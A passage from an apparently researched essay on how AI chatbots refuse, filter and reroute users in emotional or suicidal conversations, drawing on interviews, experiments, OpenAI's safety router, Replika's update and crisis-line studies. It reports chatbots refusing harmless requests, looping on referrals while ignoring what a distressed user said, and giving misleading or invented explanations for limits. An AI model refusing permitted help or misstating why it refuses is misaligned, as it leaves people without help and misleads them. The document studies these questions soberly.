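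A refusal can also be gentle but misleading. The same woman liked an apology from the companion app Replika, which said it was "still learning how to talk about this topic". The apology places the blame on the chatbot, not the user. But if the company has decided that the chatbot must not discuss the topic, the reason given is false. Saying that the limit comes from the company's rules would avoid blaming the user just as well.

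### The referral at the end

Refusals often end with advice to see a professional or call a helpline, and users disagreed most sharply about this part. The man who had mentioned his drink felt "infantilized". He said he had a telephone and a computer and did not need a machine to tell him that doctors exist. The woman with a disability was afraid that calling 988 would bring the police for a welfare check. Suggestions to take a walk outside could also upset her because they didn't account for her disability.

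The professionals generally supported referral because they thought it too risky to let a chatbot handle a crisis when nobody could predict what it would write or how the person would react. They also understood how referral might feel, and one said that giving only a crisis number could seem as if "the AI is hanging up on them". Another concluded that no reply was certain to be ethical, but that sending people to human professionals was still the best default.

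The man who had felt he was losing a friend later came to agree with the professionals. "ChatGPT did the right thing by telling me to seek assistance," he said, adding that he wished he had listened earlier without getting angry. But he lives ten minutes from a hospital and a crisis centre. The same advice would be much less useful to someone who has no transport or can't afford treatment.

A chatbot that replies with only a helpline number sends many people back to the kind of help they were trying to avoid. Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Seeking Late Night Life Lines*, collected written accounts from 53 adults who had used a chatbot in a mental health crisis, and interviewed 16 experts. About a third of the users had feared that other people would judge them, and about a third had no access to a professional or a friend at the time. Twenty-eight had never tried a helpline. Of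 the 25 who had, only three said they would often or always be likely to use one.

The experts Ajmani and colleagues interviewed regarded contact with other people as essential in a crisis, and many users did something constructive after the chat, such as turning to a friend. The researchers do not conclude that chatbots should stop making referrals. They define a responsible reply as one that makes the person more prepared to take a helpful step and less likely to take a harmful one. By that standard, a referral should address whatever is stopping the person from calling. The study wasn't about refusals, however, and 42 of the 53 users were satisfied with the conversation they described.

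Siddals and colleagues interviewed Anna, a 24-year-old in the Czech Republic who had told a chatbot that she was depressed and didn't know what to do next. It told her to speak to a professional. She replied that she was writing because she had called the local crisis line and it had not helped. The chatbot ignored this and repeated that it was only an AI and not as good as a living person, and the exchange kept repeating. "I just wanted some acceptance and warm hug," she said. Another participant had a much better experience with the chatbot Pi, which encouraged her to talk to her therapist when things got too dark. She described this as one of the ways the two agreed.

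A professional in Tang and colleagues' study suggested asking the person which they thought they might use, 988 or the Crisis Text Line. The question gives them a choice and may get them to picture making contact. Local options might also help. Some users wanted the chatbot to use their location to find nearby services, although the woman who feared a welfare check had been alarmed when 988 checked her location. Companies may have little freedom to drop referrals. Tang and colleagues note that California's SB 243 requires chatbot operators to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis hotlines, and worry that such rules will encourage standard replies that are easy to defend in court.

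### What people do afterwards

Some users accepted the refusal. The man from the online quarrel decided that it was "just a machine trying to be safe", though he still felt that nobody could help him. Others switched to another service. The woman who had written about prayer moved from ChatGPT to Gemini, which could not go as deep as she wanted but gave her some guidance. A company that counted her departure as a successful refusal would be measuring only what happened on its own service.

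People also learn what not to write. A.D., a 25-year-old American in Siddals and colleagues' study, could not work out why the chatbot had flagged his message. He began to avoid certain subjects, because "it almost hurts more than it helps when it goes wrong". Opponents of ending chats worry about this kind of concealment, and here a flag was enough to cause it. Such concealment could also make a filter look better than it is, since fewer messages would be flagged while users felt no better.

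Therapists face a similar problem when they have to report a client's suicidal plans. One professional told Tang and colleagues that clients often feel betrayed and resolve to tell the therapist nothing more, but that the two of them can usually work to repair the relationship. The professional doubted that an AI could do the same. Another proposed that the chatbot ask later whom the person had called and, if they had called nobody, encourage them to pause and call someone then. A chatbot could not do this if its model received no record of the filter's notice, because the model would have no information showing that there was anything to repair.

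### Abrupt refusal secondary harm

Ni and Yang call the damage these users describe "abrupt refusal secondary harm," meaning the psychological harm a chatbot causes when it suddenly ends an emotionally charged conversation for safety reasons, especially without any transition. The harm is secondary because the protective measure causes it, on top of whatever was already wrong.

Ni and Yang argue that a person who tells the chatbot something painful and receives an understanding reply begins to feel safe. The reply then switches to a stock warning. In their account, the person experiences this as rejection, feels ashamed or helpless, and becomes less willing to seek help from an AI or from anyone else. They support these steps with attachment theory, which holds that early bonds with caregivers shape how people respond to closeness and loss in later life, and with psychotherapy, where ending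 treatment suddenly and without preparation counts as abandonment.

The comparison with therapy is imperfect, as they admit. A chatbot and its user have no agreed goals, no informed consent and no professional accountability. Their direct evidence is a handful of user reports. In a post on the Chinese social network RedNote, one user described "100% unconditional empathy" from a chatbot until an automated warning interrupted. The user then felt isolated and disoriented.

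The interviews support the early steps of the argument much better than the last one. Several people felt rejected or ashamed, but the evidence that a refusal makes people less likely to seek human help is thin, and the man with the crisis centre nearby later wished he had taken the advice sooner. It is also hard to separate the effect of a refusal from the distress that prompted it, since someone who feels worse an hour after a crisis message might have felt worse anyway. Ni and Yang themselves say that researchers need to isolate the harm caused by the manner of refusing.

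Their alternative, the Compassionate Completion Standard, is the staged refusal from the first section, in which the chatbot acknowledges the feeling, explains the limit and offers safe options. In the full version, the chatbot also explains what it can and can't discuss before any crisis occurs. After offering the options, it helps the person plan what to say to a friend or helpline, checks whether the plan works for them, and sums up what they have done so they can return to it later.

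In Ni and Yang's sample dialogue, the chatbot slows things down, validates the person's feelings and asks how they feel about the safety rule before it lists a helpline among the options. This order could be a problem in an emergency. If each stage took one message, someone who had already taken an overdose of tablets would read three messages before seeing a way to get help. The chatbot could easily avoid this by putting the urgent question and the helpline number first and leaving the explanation for later.

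The standard is still a hypothesis, and Ni and Yang ask for randomised trials to test, among other things, whether the extra steps keep people in dangerous conversations longer. Ni founded a company that works on human-AI interaction in education and mental health, though Ni and Yang declare that the paper promotes no product.

### Experiments with general users

Larger studies have measured reactions to refusals more precisely, but among people who were not in distress. For *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), Zheng, Hu and colleagues recruited 480 adults in the United States through an online research platform. Each participant sent two questions from a prepared list, such as "How do vaccines work?", to each of four chatbots. The researchers gave participants a motive to imagine for each question, such as studying medicine or writing a speech that falsely claims vaccines are harmful.

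One of the two questions got a full answer and the other got one of four kinds of refusal. A direct refusal simply declined. An explained refusal added a reason, and a redirection offered related information instead. "Partial compliance" gave a vague, general answer without ever mentioning that it was leaving anything out. Participants rated each reply immediately on seven-point scales, which produced 3,840 ratings of question and reply. The researchers' regression implies these averages:

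| Reply | Satisfaction | Frustration | Disturbance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 5.52 | 2.30 | 1.88 |
| Partial compliance | 4.11 | 3.41 | 2.14 |
| Explained refusal | 2.84 | 4.61 | 3.08 |
| Redirection | 2.78 | 4.57 | 2.98 |
| Direct refusal | 2.07 | 5.15 | 3.46 |

A direct refusal lowered satisfaction by 3.45 points compared with a full answer, more than half the scale. Partial compliance lowered it by only 1.41. Adding a reason or an alternative to a plain refusal raised satisfaction by about 0.7 to 0.8 points, a worthwhile gain but a small part of the loss. The disturbance scale, which measured whether participants felt bothered, hurt or distressed, is probably the closest to what the interviewees described. Direct refusals raised disturbance by 1.58 points, while partial compliance raised it by 0.26.

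The imagined motive had almost no effect on how people rated a reply. Their ratings depended far more on whether the reply matched what they expected. Zheng and colleagues also tested six reward models, which often ranked partial compliance last among the refusals, even though participants liked it best. Training on such scores would discourage partial compliance.

Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, used real choices from Chatbot Arena instead of assigned questions. Visitors to this website type a request, read replies from two models and pick the better one or declare a tie. Pasch labelled 3,500 replies by hand, trained a classifier on them that was right 88% of the time, and used it to sort the replies in 49,938 comparisons, each based on a single request.

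| Type of reply | Share of comparisons won | Share won against an ordinary reply |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reply | 36% | – |
| Refusal for lack of ability or information | 16% | 13% |
| Refusal on ethical grounds | 8% | 4% |

An ethical refusal lowered a reply's chance of winning by about 37 percentage points, after adjusting for the models involved and the length and relevance of the replies. A refusal for technical reasons lowered it by 21 points, and voicing an ethical concern but then attempting the task lowered it by only 7. People seem to mind "I won't" more than "I can't", which may be why users responded well to Replika's line about still learning.

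Wording mattered among the ethical refusals as well. An increase of one standard deviation in length raised the chance of winning by 9 percentage points, and a similar increase in how closely the refusal matched the request raised it by 1.6. Visitors were also a little more forgiving when OpenAI's moderation tool had flagged the request as potentially harmful. Those refusals won 11% of the time, compared with 7% for unflagged requests. About 70% of the ethical refusals were responses to unflagged requests, which included jokes and questions about cheating in video games.

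### Why these preferences may not hold in a crisis

Both experiments mainly measure whether people got what they asked for. That is a reasonable standard for a question about vaccines, but the man who asks how many sleeping tablets are dangerous might well prefer a reply that gives the number. On Chatbot Arena, his vote for that reply would count against the model that had protected him by withholding the number. Pasch's breakdown of flagged requests has categories such as violence and illegal activity but none for self-harm, so it can't show how visitors judge refusals on that subject.

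Partial compliance is a poor model for a reply to him. A vague paragraph about the risks of sleeping tablets would withhold the number but would not ask whether he was suicidal or tell him whom to call. It would also hide the refusal, and the woman who preferred hard refusals objected to that. He needs a reply that openly refuses one thing and offers a good deal of help with everything else, but Zheng and colleagues' participants never saw a reply like that.

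The experiments may also underestimate how much a refusal can hurt, because their participants sent a single message and had no relationship with the chatbot to lose. Someone who has been confiding in it for an hour, when no friend is awake, has far more at stake. But much of the frustration that Zheng and colleagues measured probably came from how absurd the refusals were. Most people would be annoyed if a chatbot declined to explain the benefits of a balanced diet. A person who has just disclosed a suicide plan may find a refusal less surprising, particularly if the chatbot explained its limits beforehand.

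Length is another example. Visitors to Chatbot Arena preferred longer refusals, perhaps because a longer reply suggests more effort. But a person in a panic may be able to read only two sentences, and a long explanation could push the helpline number off the screen.

Both experiments also collected ratings right after the reply. The man who was angry at ChatGPT and later grateful would have given it a terrible score that evening. We can't assume that most people change their minds as he did, because someone badly hurt by a refusal may have stopped using chatbots and never seen an invitation to an interview. Neither experiment measured whether people were safe the next day and had talked to anyone, which is what matters in a crisis.

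The interview studies tell us only slightly more about people at immediate risk. Only four of Ajmani and colleagues' 53 users described turning to the chatbot while actively suicidal, and Tang and colleagues' users included people who wanted coaching or relationship advice. These accounts show that refusals can hurt people who are lonely or upset, but the effect on someone at immediate risk still has to be largely inferred.

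### Who wrote the refusal

There is an even larger gap in the evidence comparing filters with in-character responses. Tang and colleagues define a refusal as any failure to engage with a request as the user would expect from the context. This covers blunt notices and gentle changes of subject, whether a filter or the model produced them. The definition suits a study of experience, because users react to what they can see, but it also means that the 13 users who had met refusals can't be divided into those stopped by a filter and those turned away by the model.

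Users often couldn't tell where a refusal came from. While searching for accounts, the researchers found that people who did not recognise a refusal as a safety measure often reported that the chatbot had "stopped working". Those who did recognise one guessed its source from its style. The woman who had written about prayer said that "the safety model" had popped up. She may have been right, since a safety router could have passed her message to another model, but a fixed notice or an awkward reply from the usual model could have looked much the same.

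Siddals and colleagues' interviews contain a clearer contrast. A.D.'s flagged message sounds like the work of a filter. Anna's chatbot kept answering and arguing with her, which suggests that the model was refusing her itself. Both users were unhappy, and the researchers group both experiences under "safety guardrails". Anna got a reply to every message and still felt that she had to fight for some warmth. If these guesses are right, her case shows that keeping the model in the conversation doesn't guarantee a better experience.

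The experiments don't resolve the question either, because none of them varies which component steps in. GPT-4o wrote every reply that Zheng and colleagues used, including the curt ones, so the replies differed in wording but came from the same model. Pasch's classifier takes only the text and the request as input, so it can't distinguish a filter's refusal from the model's. *Privacy assurances and professional-boundary warnings in generative AI mental health chatbots*, a randomised experiment with written scenarios, varies what a chatbot tells people about privacy and its professional limits.

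If a filter and a model displayed the same words at the same moment, users could not react differently, because they could not tell which was which. The choice of component matters because it changes what can happen, such as the model asking a question about Friday or a late filter notice making half a reply vanish. A fair experiment would therefore compare a kind, well-timed filter notice with a well-trained model, and would follow the conversation for several more turns.

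A second comparison could show all participants the same message but tell half that an automatic safety system sent it and half that the assistant did. This would test whether people take a refusal less personally when they are told it came from something other than the assistant. The interviews give reasons to expect either result. One woman was glad to know when she had triggered the system, while another saw hard refusals as a message from a corporation that did not care.

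Either comparison would need about 200 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a half-point difference on the seven-point scale, if ratings varied about as much as in Tang and colleagues' survey (a standard deviation of roughly 1.8). Participants could talk about a real but manageable worry. That would be closer to a crisis than a question about vaccines is, and it wouldn't put anyone in danger.

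*Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health Intervention*, an exploratory randomised trial, suggests a "dismantling study" for services that already combine several safeguards, to examine separately what each layer contributes. In the trial, every reply the system generated passed a safety review and no serious adverse events occurred. These results are reassuring about the safeguards as a whole, but they can't show whether users would have been just as safe, and interrupted less often, with one layer fewer.

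## What happens to the model's character

Someone who has talked to a chatbot for an hour knows roughly how it writes, so a reply in a different style stands out even if its content is sensible. The change can come from a filter's prewritten notice, a different model that answers a single message, or stock phrases that the chat model learned in training. Unlike persona drift, which is gradual, this change happens within one reply. How the chat model writes next depends largely on the text it receives afterwards.

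### What the model receives on the next turn

The app's developer decides how much of the conversation the model receives with each new message, and whether that includes a filter's notice. Suppose the woman who wanted help with a goodbye message gets the filter's warm notice with the 988 number, then types, "What was that? I only wanted an email."

| What the app puts in the history | What the model can do next |
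|---|---|
| Nothing about the notice | It can't tell what "that" means, and may invent an explanation |
| The notice, as if the model had written it | It can discuss the notice, but will probably defend it or apologise for it as its own |
| The notice, with a label saying that a filter wrote it | It can explain that an automatic check stepped in, then ask what she meant about her family |

The label has a cost too, since a false alarm could leave the model wary for the rest of the chat.

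When a second model answers, its reply would normally enter the conversation history as an ordinary assistant message. The usual model then continues as though it had written that reply, and Anthropic's prefilling tests showed that such text can strongly influence what comes next. A stiff reply may therefore make later ones stiffer, but a careful answer to a frightening message could help the usual model stay careful. Unless the reply is labeled, the usual model has no reliable way to tell the user that another model stepped in.

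Chatbots sometimes acknowledge to users that they have changed. *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025), an analysis of a Reddit community for people with AI partners, quotes a user whom GPT-5 had told that it was not the same companion as before. The model had in fact changed, but a chatbot can write a sentence like that without any record of what its predecessor was like.

Stock phrases from the chat model itself leave no such gap in the history, and the model can explain them if the user asks. *Persistent Personas?* (2025) found that models playing a persona were at first more likely than ordinary models to refuse harmless requests. In conversations about the persona, these refusals became more common as the chat went on. In conversations about a task, the models often switched to explaining things as the ordinary assistant would, instead of refusing outright. A user would see the character's voice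 disappear for a paragraph, perhaps with no sign that the model was withholding anything.

### The ChatGPT safety router

OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2 September 2025) announced that ChatGPT would soon send some sensitive conversations to a reasoning model, "like when our system detects signs of acute distress", whichever model the user had picked. ChatGPT already had a router that chose between quick chat models and slower reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. OpenAI said reasoning models followed its safety guidelines more consistently and were harder to manipulate.

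Users discovered the router on 27 September. The screen didn't show when a switch happened, but the technical data behind the replies did. *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models* (Lex, 2025) describes one field that showed an "auto-switcher" had acted and another that named the replying model as "gpt-5-chat-safety", which OpenAI had not documented. The Decoder reported that there also seemed to be a second hidden model, for prompts that might be asking for something illegal.

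Lex, a pseudonymous user, analysed 48 exchanges with a ChatGPT persona called Nexus. The ordinary GPT-5 replied to the message "Distil that last reply for me," while the safety model replied to "That's amazing, Nexus. Distil it now for me." Both messages ask for the same thing, and neither shows distress. Lex concludes that the router was policing affection towards the chatbot, and calls the evidence irrefutable.

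The pair is good evidence that something other than the task triggered the switch. But the second message adds both praise and a name, so we can't tell which mattered, and the router may also have taken earlier messages into account. Forty-eight exchanges from one person's tests can't show how often the router acted needlessly on everyone else. Lex also accuses OpenAI of contradicting its announcement. That is only partly fair, because the post gave acute distress as one example of a sensitive conversation, though few people who read it would have expected a compliment to trigger a switch.

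Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, responded on 28 September that OpenAI had started testing a safety router for "sensitive and emotional topics" (reproduced in Willison, 2025). He wrote that routing happened message by message, that any switch was temporary, and that the router might use either a reasoning model or a version of GPT-5 designed for such topics. ChatGPT would "tell you which model is active when asked".

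Letting users ask which model is active is a poor substitute for notifying them of a switch, because they have to suspect one first. The router also selects a model separately for each message, so the usual model may be active again when the user asks. A correct answer would then not identify the model that wrote the strange reply. The question might even cause a switch, since The Decoder reported that prompts about the model's own persona or awareness triggered switches.

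Routing message by message also makes the voice change often. If a router sent a random 30% of messages to the safer model, a conversation with 20 replies would change voice about eight times (19 × 2 × 0.3 × 0.7). Emotional messages tend to cluster, so the real number would probably be lower. A router that stayed with the safer model until the conversation had calmed down would change voice only twice, but would keep the user away from their chosen model for longer.

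Many of the complaints came from paying customers. Nield reported in *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers who accuse it of secretly switching* that users could not turn the routing off and had trouble telling when it happened. One wrote that the menu for choosing a model was "now basically UI theater". Others said they felt patronised, or objected that OpenAI was blurring the line between protecting children and restricting everyone.

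The complaint about secrecy is the strongest, because OpenAI could have resolved it without weakening the safeguard by adding a line under the reply saying that another model had answered. The line might embarrass someone who has just disclosed something painful, and it would help people learn which words to avoid. But users were already learning which words to avoid from the technical data, and those who didn't know where to look were left to wonder why the chatbot had changed.

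Digital Watch's *New ChatGPT model reduces unsafe replies by up to 80%* reports that undesired replies fell by 65 to 80% after OpenAI's October 2025 update, which was made with more than 170 mental health clinicians. The update combined a retrained default model with routing to safer models, so it is hard to tell how much of the drop came from the router.

OpenAI has since changed the models on both sides of the switch. It retired GPT-4o and GPT-5 from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, so people who had objected to being moved off GPT-4o for one message can no longer use it in ChatGPT at all. It has also trained ChatGPT itself to de-escalate, with the help of the safety summaries described earlier. Its help page *What to expect when models change* acknowledges that even subtle changes in a model's replies can feel disruptive, and points people who are struggling to crisis support. It is unclear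 whether the router still works as it did in 2025 or whether users now get a notice.

OpenAI made a different kind of intervention visible to users when it introduced GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. It announced that safety monitoring might pause or stop a conversation so that the user could review it and decide how to proceed. The monitor looks for AI agents that may have misread their instructions, not for users in distress. Pausing would be a bad way to treat someone in crisis, but a system can show a notice without pausing the conversation.

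### What happens when a change lasts

Most research on sudden changes of character concerns lasting changes, so it applies only by analogy to a single notice or rerouted reply. The best-studied case began on 3 February 2023, when Italy's data protection authority ordered the companion app Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could access sexual content. Replika removed erotic role-play for users everywhere. Companions that had flirted back now replied, "let's change the subject".

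*Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) compared 12,793 posts from Replika communities on Reddit before and after the change. Negative posts rose from about 23 a day to 141. People were also posting much more overall, but the negative share of posts still rose, from about 25% to 38%. No similar rise occurred at the same time of year in 2022. Posts containing terms from a mental health word list, such as "I want to die", rose from 4 (0.13%) to 63 (0.65%). The researchers also read 100 posts that a classifier had marked as sad. Sixty linked the sadness to changes in the companion, and 40 described losing it completely.

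These posts came from people who cared enough to write them, and some were angry about losing a feature they had paid for. To test cause and effect, De Freitas and colleagues asked 320 users of companion apps to imagine an update. In one version the companion stayed the same. In another it lost interest in deep conversation and turned cold. Half of the participants also read that they could return to the old companion. These are their average ratings for mourning, out of 100:

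| Imagined update | No way back | Option to return |
|---|---|---|
| Companion stays the same | 8 | 16 |
| Companion turns cold | 51 | 39 |

Being able to return to the old version reduced mourning after the cold update but did not eliminate it. This is mildly encouraging for brief interruptions, after which the old voice comes back on its own. But the participants were predicting their feelings about a scenario that described outright rejection, and most safety notices are less hurtful than that.

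A further experiment with 302 users is less encouraging for routers. Participants who imagined their companion getting better at understanding emotions and staying on topic rated its identity as much more discontinuous than those whose companion stayed the same (46 against 18 on a 100-point scale). They also reported slightly more mourning (21 against 14). Users could therefore feel that a rerouted reply came from someone else, even if it was better than the usual model's.

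This research extended to a general-purpose chatbot after GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o in August 2025. For *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025), Naito collected 150 posts from the first 48 hours, nearly all from X. Naito and GPT-5-Thinking sorted them independently, and Naito settled the disagreements. Attachment to the old model appeared in 78% of the 74 Japanese posts and 38% of the 76 English ones. Naito attributes the gap to a more interdependent sense of self in Japan, but the study didn't measure this, and the two groups may have used X differently. Naito chose search terms to find reactions to the loss of GPT-4o, so neither percentage describes ChatGPT's users in general.

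Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, found a lower rate in a larger set. About 27% of 1,482 English #Keep4o posts, written by only 381 accounts, expressed attachment, while 13% were about work or other practical dependence. Many of the writers objected above all to having no choice, and one told OpenAI, "I want to be able to pick who I talk to." OpenAI brought GPT-4o back as an option within days. Seven weeks later, the router overrode that choice again, which probably explains some of the anger it caused.

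Users reacted more mildly to GPT-5 than to the changes at Replika. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes later work by De Freitas and colleagues in which Replika's users expressed more sadness and more often described a total loss of the companion's persona. In both groups, people who treated the chatbot as a partner were more likely to express poor mental health. The same interruption will probably disturb people in such relationships more than people who want help with a spreadsheet.

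*Disrupted Companionship* (2026) is the only study here that includes the router itself. Do, Yuan and colleagues compiled 30 changes that companies had made to AI companions. They classed the router as high-risk because it restricted a way of relating that users already had and OpenAI had not communicated it adequately beforehand. For 19 of the changes, they also tracked language on Reddit from 90 days before to 14 days after. On average, the odds that a post expressed suicidal thoughts rose by about 11.5% at the time of a change, with a plausible range from a 1% fall to a 25% rise. This average covers very different events, including complete shutdowns, so it can't isolate the effect of routing. Do and colleagues also left out most changes that had caused no visible complaint, which would tend to make the average look worse.

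*Identity Continuity in Long-Term Embodied AI Relationships* (2026) gives one reason to expect less harm from a single interruption. It proposes that people feel a loss when several telling features of a companion change at once and they can't fit the mismatch into their existing picture of it. One odd reply would usually be easy to fit into that picture. For example, an interviewee in *Large Language Lovers* (2026), by Lee, Bo and colleagues, excused a companion's glitches "because he's a digital entity".

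The analogy to Replika gets stronger as interruptions become more frequent. Someone who talks mostly about feelings could get a large share of their replies from the safety model, which is close to a lasting change in character. Replika's "Let's change the subject" was also only a short reply, but users got it every time they tried to resume what they had been doing.

### The case for one voice

The first advantage of having the chat model decline in its own voice is that it can refuse one thing without dropping everything else the user has said. It can also answer questions about the limit, such as whether the user may still talk about an argument they had the night before.

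A companion can decline a request without breaking character. *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2026) recommends that companions express concern, hesitation and disagreement, and move from supportive mirroring to gentle challenge when they detect signs of risk. If a companion has disagreed with its user about small things for months, a refusal on a serious matter will fit its character, whereas the same refusal would seem out of character from one that has agreed with everything.

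Lee and colleagues' research offers some support for this. They surveyed 43 people in close relationships with chatbots and interviewed 13, and some described the companion "calling them out" as a milestone in the relationship. Disagreement evidently doesn't have to damage trust. But the participants were volunteers from companion communities, and being challenged over an opinion is much easier to accept than being refused help at a desperate moment.

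Trust is also useful, since a person may take a suggestion to call a friend more seriously when it comes from a character they like. But the same trust gives the company that trains the model more influence over the user, and it may deepen an attachment that the next model update will break.

### The case for a separate voice

The first reason to use a separate voice is honesty about who is deciding. Ben Shneiderman, a computer science professor, objected in 2023 to a ChatGPT refusal that began "My apologies". A first-person apology makes a company's policy look like the chatbot's own reluctance. According to Kashmir Hill's reporting in the New York Times, relayed by FlowingData, Shneiderman wanted the refusal to "clarify responsibility" by saying GPT-4 had been "designed by OpenAI so that it does not respond to requests like this". Users who disagree with the limit would then know whom to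 complain to.

A separate, plainly worded notice can also avoid imitating care. When a model writes that it is worried about someone, the sentence may comfort them, but it may also lead them to believe that somebody is watching over them. This risk is a reason to use plain wording more than a reason to use a filter, because the filter's line "You don't have to face this alone" imitates companionship as much as anything the model might write.

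The last advantage is clarity, since a notice that looks different from the chat is hard to mistake for ordinary conversation. It would have spared one interviewee the soft refusals that she felt polluted the voice she relied on. A separate notice may also protect the user's relationship with the character. Lee and colleagues found that people generally saw model changes as outside forces acting on their companions, not as the companions' own choices. One person complained that the guardrails "refuse to let him speak".

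But that complaint also shows the weakness of a separate voice. It makes clear who set the limit, which can give users a reason to dismiss the limit. A user who takes the safety message for censorship may ignore the helpline number in it. Three of Lee and colleagues' interviewees suspected that guardrails existed to protect companies from liability. Many people changed how they wrote to avoid triggering the guardrails, and some moved their companions to other services.

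### Keeping the voice and naming the rule

Much of this disagreement disappears if the model can name the limit without changing its manner. The earlier reply to the man with the sleeping tablets needs only one more sentence after the refusal:

"I won't give you a number. OpenAI trained me not to, whoever asks."

The rest of that reply, including the question about suicide and the helpline number, can stay the same. The new sentence names the company, as Shneiderman wanted, and doesn't imitate care. The wording, at least, can satisfy most of what both sides ask for.

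It is harder to make sure the disclosure is true. "OpenAI trained me not to" is a fair summary if the company has published that policy, as OpenAI has on self-harm instructions. "Rule 14 forbids it" might be invented, because training doesn't give the model a list of rules to consult. If the limit comes from the system prompt, the model can report it accurately, unless the developer has told it to keep the prompt secret. If a filter intervened, the model needs the label in its conversation history, or it may invent an explanation, as ChatGPT did for Brooks.

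A developer could easily test the combination by showing readers the last ten messages of a conversation, followed by a refusal with or without the sentence about the company. The readers would judge whether the same assistant wrote the refusal and who set the limit. If the sentence helped them see that the company had set the limit, and didn't make the refusal seem to come from a different assistant, the developer would have little reason to leave it out.

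It is harder for a model to explain where a limit comes from when it is playing a persona. A model playing a gruff sea captain can't mention OpenAI without leaving the story. Some companion apps also sell the impression of a partner with a will of its own, and "the company trained me not to" undermines that impression. But the limit does come from the company, and a persona that can be maintained only by hiding this will mislead users when they need to know what they are talking to.

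## What crisis-line research shows

When a chatbot gives someone a helpline number, the worker who answers faces many of the same decisions as the chatbot's designers, including how closely to follow a script, when to refer a caller elsewhere, how to end a conversation, and when to act against a caller's wishes. Researchers have studied these decisions for decades by listening to calls, analysing text messages and interviewing callers afterwards. They have run very few randomised trials, partly because callers are usually anonymous and partly because experiments on acutely suicidal people raise ethical problems, as *Intervention among Suicidal Men* points out.

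Helplines also have different aims. Counsellors at the 988 Lifeline, a network of more than 200 local centres in the United States, assess how much danger a caller is in and help them plan how to stay safe. Volunteers at Samaritans in the United Kingdom mainly listen, without judging or directing the caller, according to *Talk Time Differences Between Interregional and Intraregional Calls to a Crisis Helpline*.

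### How callers fare

*An evaluation of crisis hotline outcomes. Part 2* (Gould, Kalafat and colleagues, 2007) assessed 1,085 suicidal callers to eight American centres at the beginning and end of their calls. Callers' intent to die, hopelessness and psychological pain all fell during the call. The researchers reached 380 of them (35%) again within three weeks. Hopelessness and pain had continued to fall, but intent to die had not, and 43% of these callers had felt suicidal again.

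A caller's intent to die at the end of the call best predicted whether they would be suicidal later. A counsellor who asks about intent before hanging up therefore learns who most needs another call. If a program closes a chat at the first mention of suicide, it can't ask about intent at the end of the conversation.

The best recent evidence on 988 comes from interviews in 2020 and 2021, shortly before the Lifeline switched to its three-digit number. Gould, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *National Suicide Prevention Lifeline (Now 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline)*, interviewed 437 adults who had been suicidal when they called one of 12 centres. Nearly 98% said the call had helped, and 88% said it had done at least a little to stop them from killing themselves. Most of the others said they had not been at risk of acting on their thoughts. Even so, 41% had thought about suicide again by the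 time of the interview, on average 13 days after the call.

These figures probably overstate how much the service helped. Counsellors chose whom to ask about the study, and they asked at the end of the call, which left out anyone who had hung up in anger. They did not ask callers who needed emergency services. Of the 1,169 people they asked, 269 refused, and the researchers later failed to reach many others or persuade them to take part. The study also had no comparison group, and people tend to call when they feel worst, so some would have felt better two weeks later without calling.

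Observers have given less positive reports than callers. Mishara and Daigle, in *Effects of Different Telephone Intervention Styles With Suicidal Callers*, report that researchers listening to 617 calls to two centres heard the caller's depressed mood lift in only 14% of calls and the urgency of the suicidal danger fall in 27%. This doesn't necessarily contradict the later interviews, because someone can still be miserable at the end of a call and be glad afterwards that they made it. But it suggests that mood at the end of a conversation is a poor measure of whether it helped, for chatbots as well as for helplines.

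Other studies mostly have similar findings and the same weaknesses. *Low-threshold secondary and tertiary suicide prevention measures*, a recent review, found nine studies of telephone helplines, including one of Samaritans, and all nine reported less suicidal distress after the call. *The Effectiveness of Crisis Line Services* reviewed 17 studies that followed callers for longer, from about a week to four years. Most compared the same callers before and after, with no control group, and only one was a randomised trial.

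### Scripts and adaptation

In the largest study of what telephone helpers do, *Comparing models of helper behavior to actual practice in telephone crisis intervention*, Mishara, Chagnon and colleagues (2007) listened silently to 2,611 live calls at 14 centres in an American suicide prevention network and rated what the helpers did. The quality of help varied greatly between centres. Helpers established good rapport at the start of 81% of calls, but only half of them asked about suicidal thoughts, according to a summary by Jaycox, Ramchand and colleagues in *RAND's Silent Monitoring Protocol for Assessing Suicide Crisis Line Call Content*.

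The monitoring team then compared helpers' behaviour with how callers changed during 1,431 crisis calls. Callers did better when helpers showed empathy and respect, made good contact and worked with them on the problem. Active listening, in which the helper mostly reflects back what the caller has said and leaves the solution to them, was not significantly linked to better outcomes. The earlier research by Mishara and Daigle had found better results with a less directive style, so the evidence on this point is mixed. Still, a chatbot that only replies "It sounds as though things are very hard right now" may be leaving out something more useful, which is working with the person on the problem.

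The best argument for some kind of script is that people forget to ask about suicide or find the question embarrassing, and a checklist can correct that. But a required question doesn't need fixed wording, and studies of text counselling suggest that the wording should vary.

Text counselling is the closest human counterpart to a chatbot, since each side sees only the other's written words. *Large-scale Analysis of Counseling Conversations* (Althoff, Clark and Leskovec, 2016) examined 80,885 conversations from a free crisis service. Afterwards, the service asked each texter whether they felt better, the same or worse, and 15,555 (19%) answered. The researchers ranked the 113 counsellors who had enough rated conversations, then compared the top 40 with the bottom 40. Texters felt better after 66 to 86% of a top counsellor's conversations and 42 to 59% of a bottom counsellor's.

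Althoff and colleagues measured adaptation by comparing the words counsellors used in conversations that ended well with those they used in conversations that ended badly. The wording was similar at the start and became less similar as the conversations went on, especially among the top counsellors. This suggests that the better counsellors noticed when a conversation was going badly and tried something else.

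The researchers also grouped texters' opening explanations that were nearly identical, to see how different counsellors replied to the same thing.

| Counsellors' replies to similar openings | Top 40 | Bottom 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in words | 15.8 | 11.8 |
| Checked that they had understood | 12.6% | 4.1% |
| Asked about suicidal thoughts | 13.5% | 10.3% |
| Thanked the texter for sharing | 6.3% | 2.4% |

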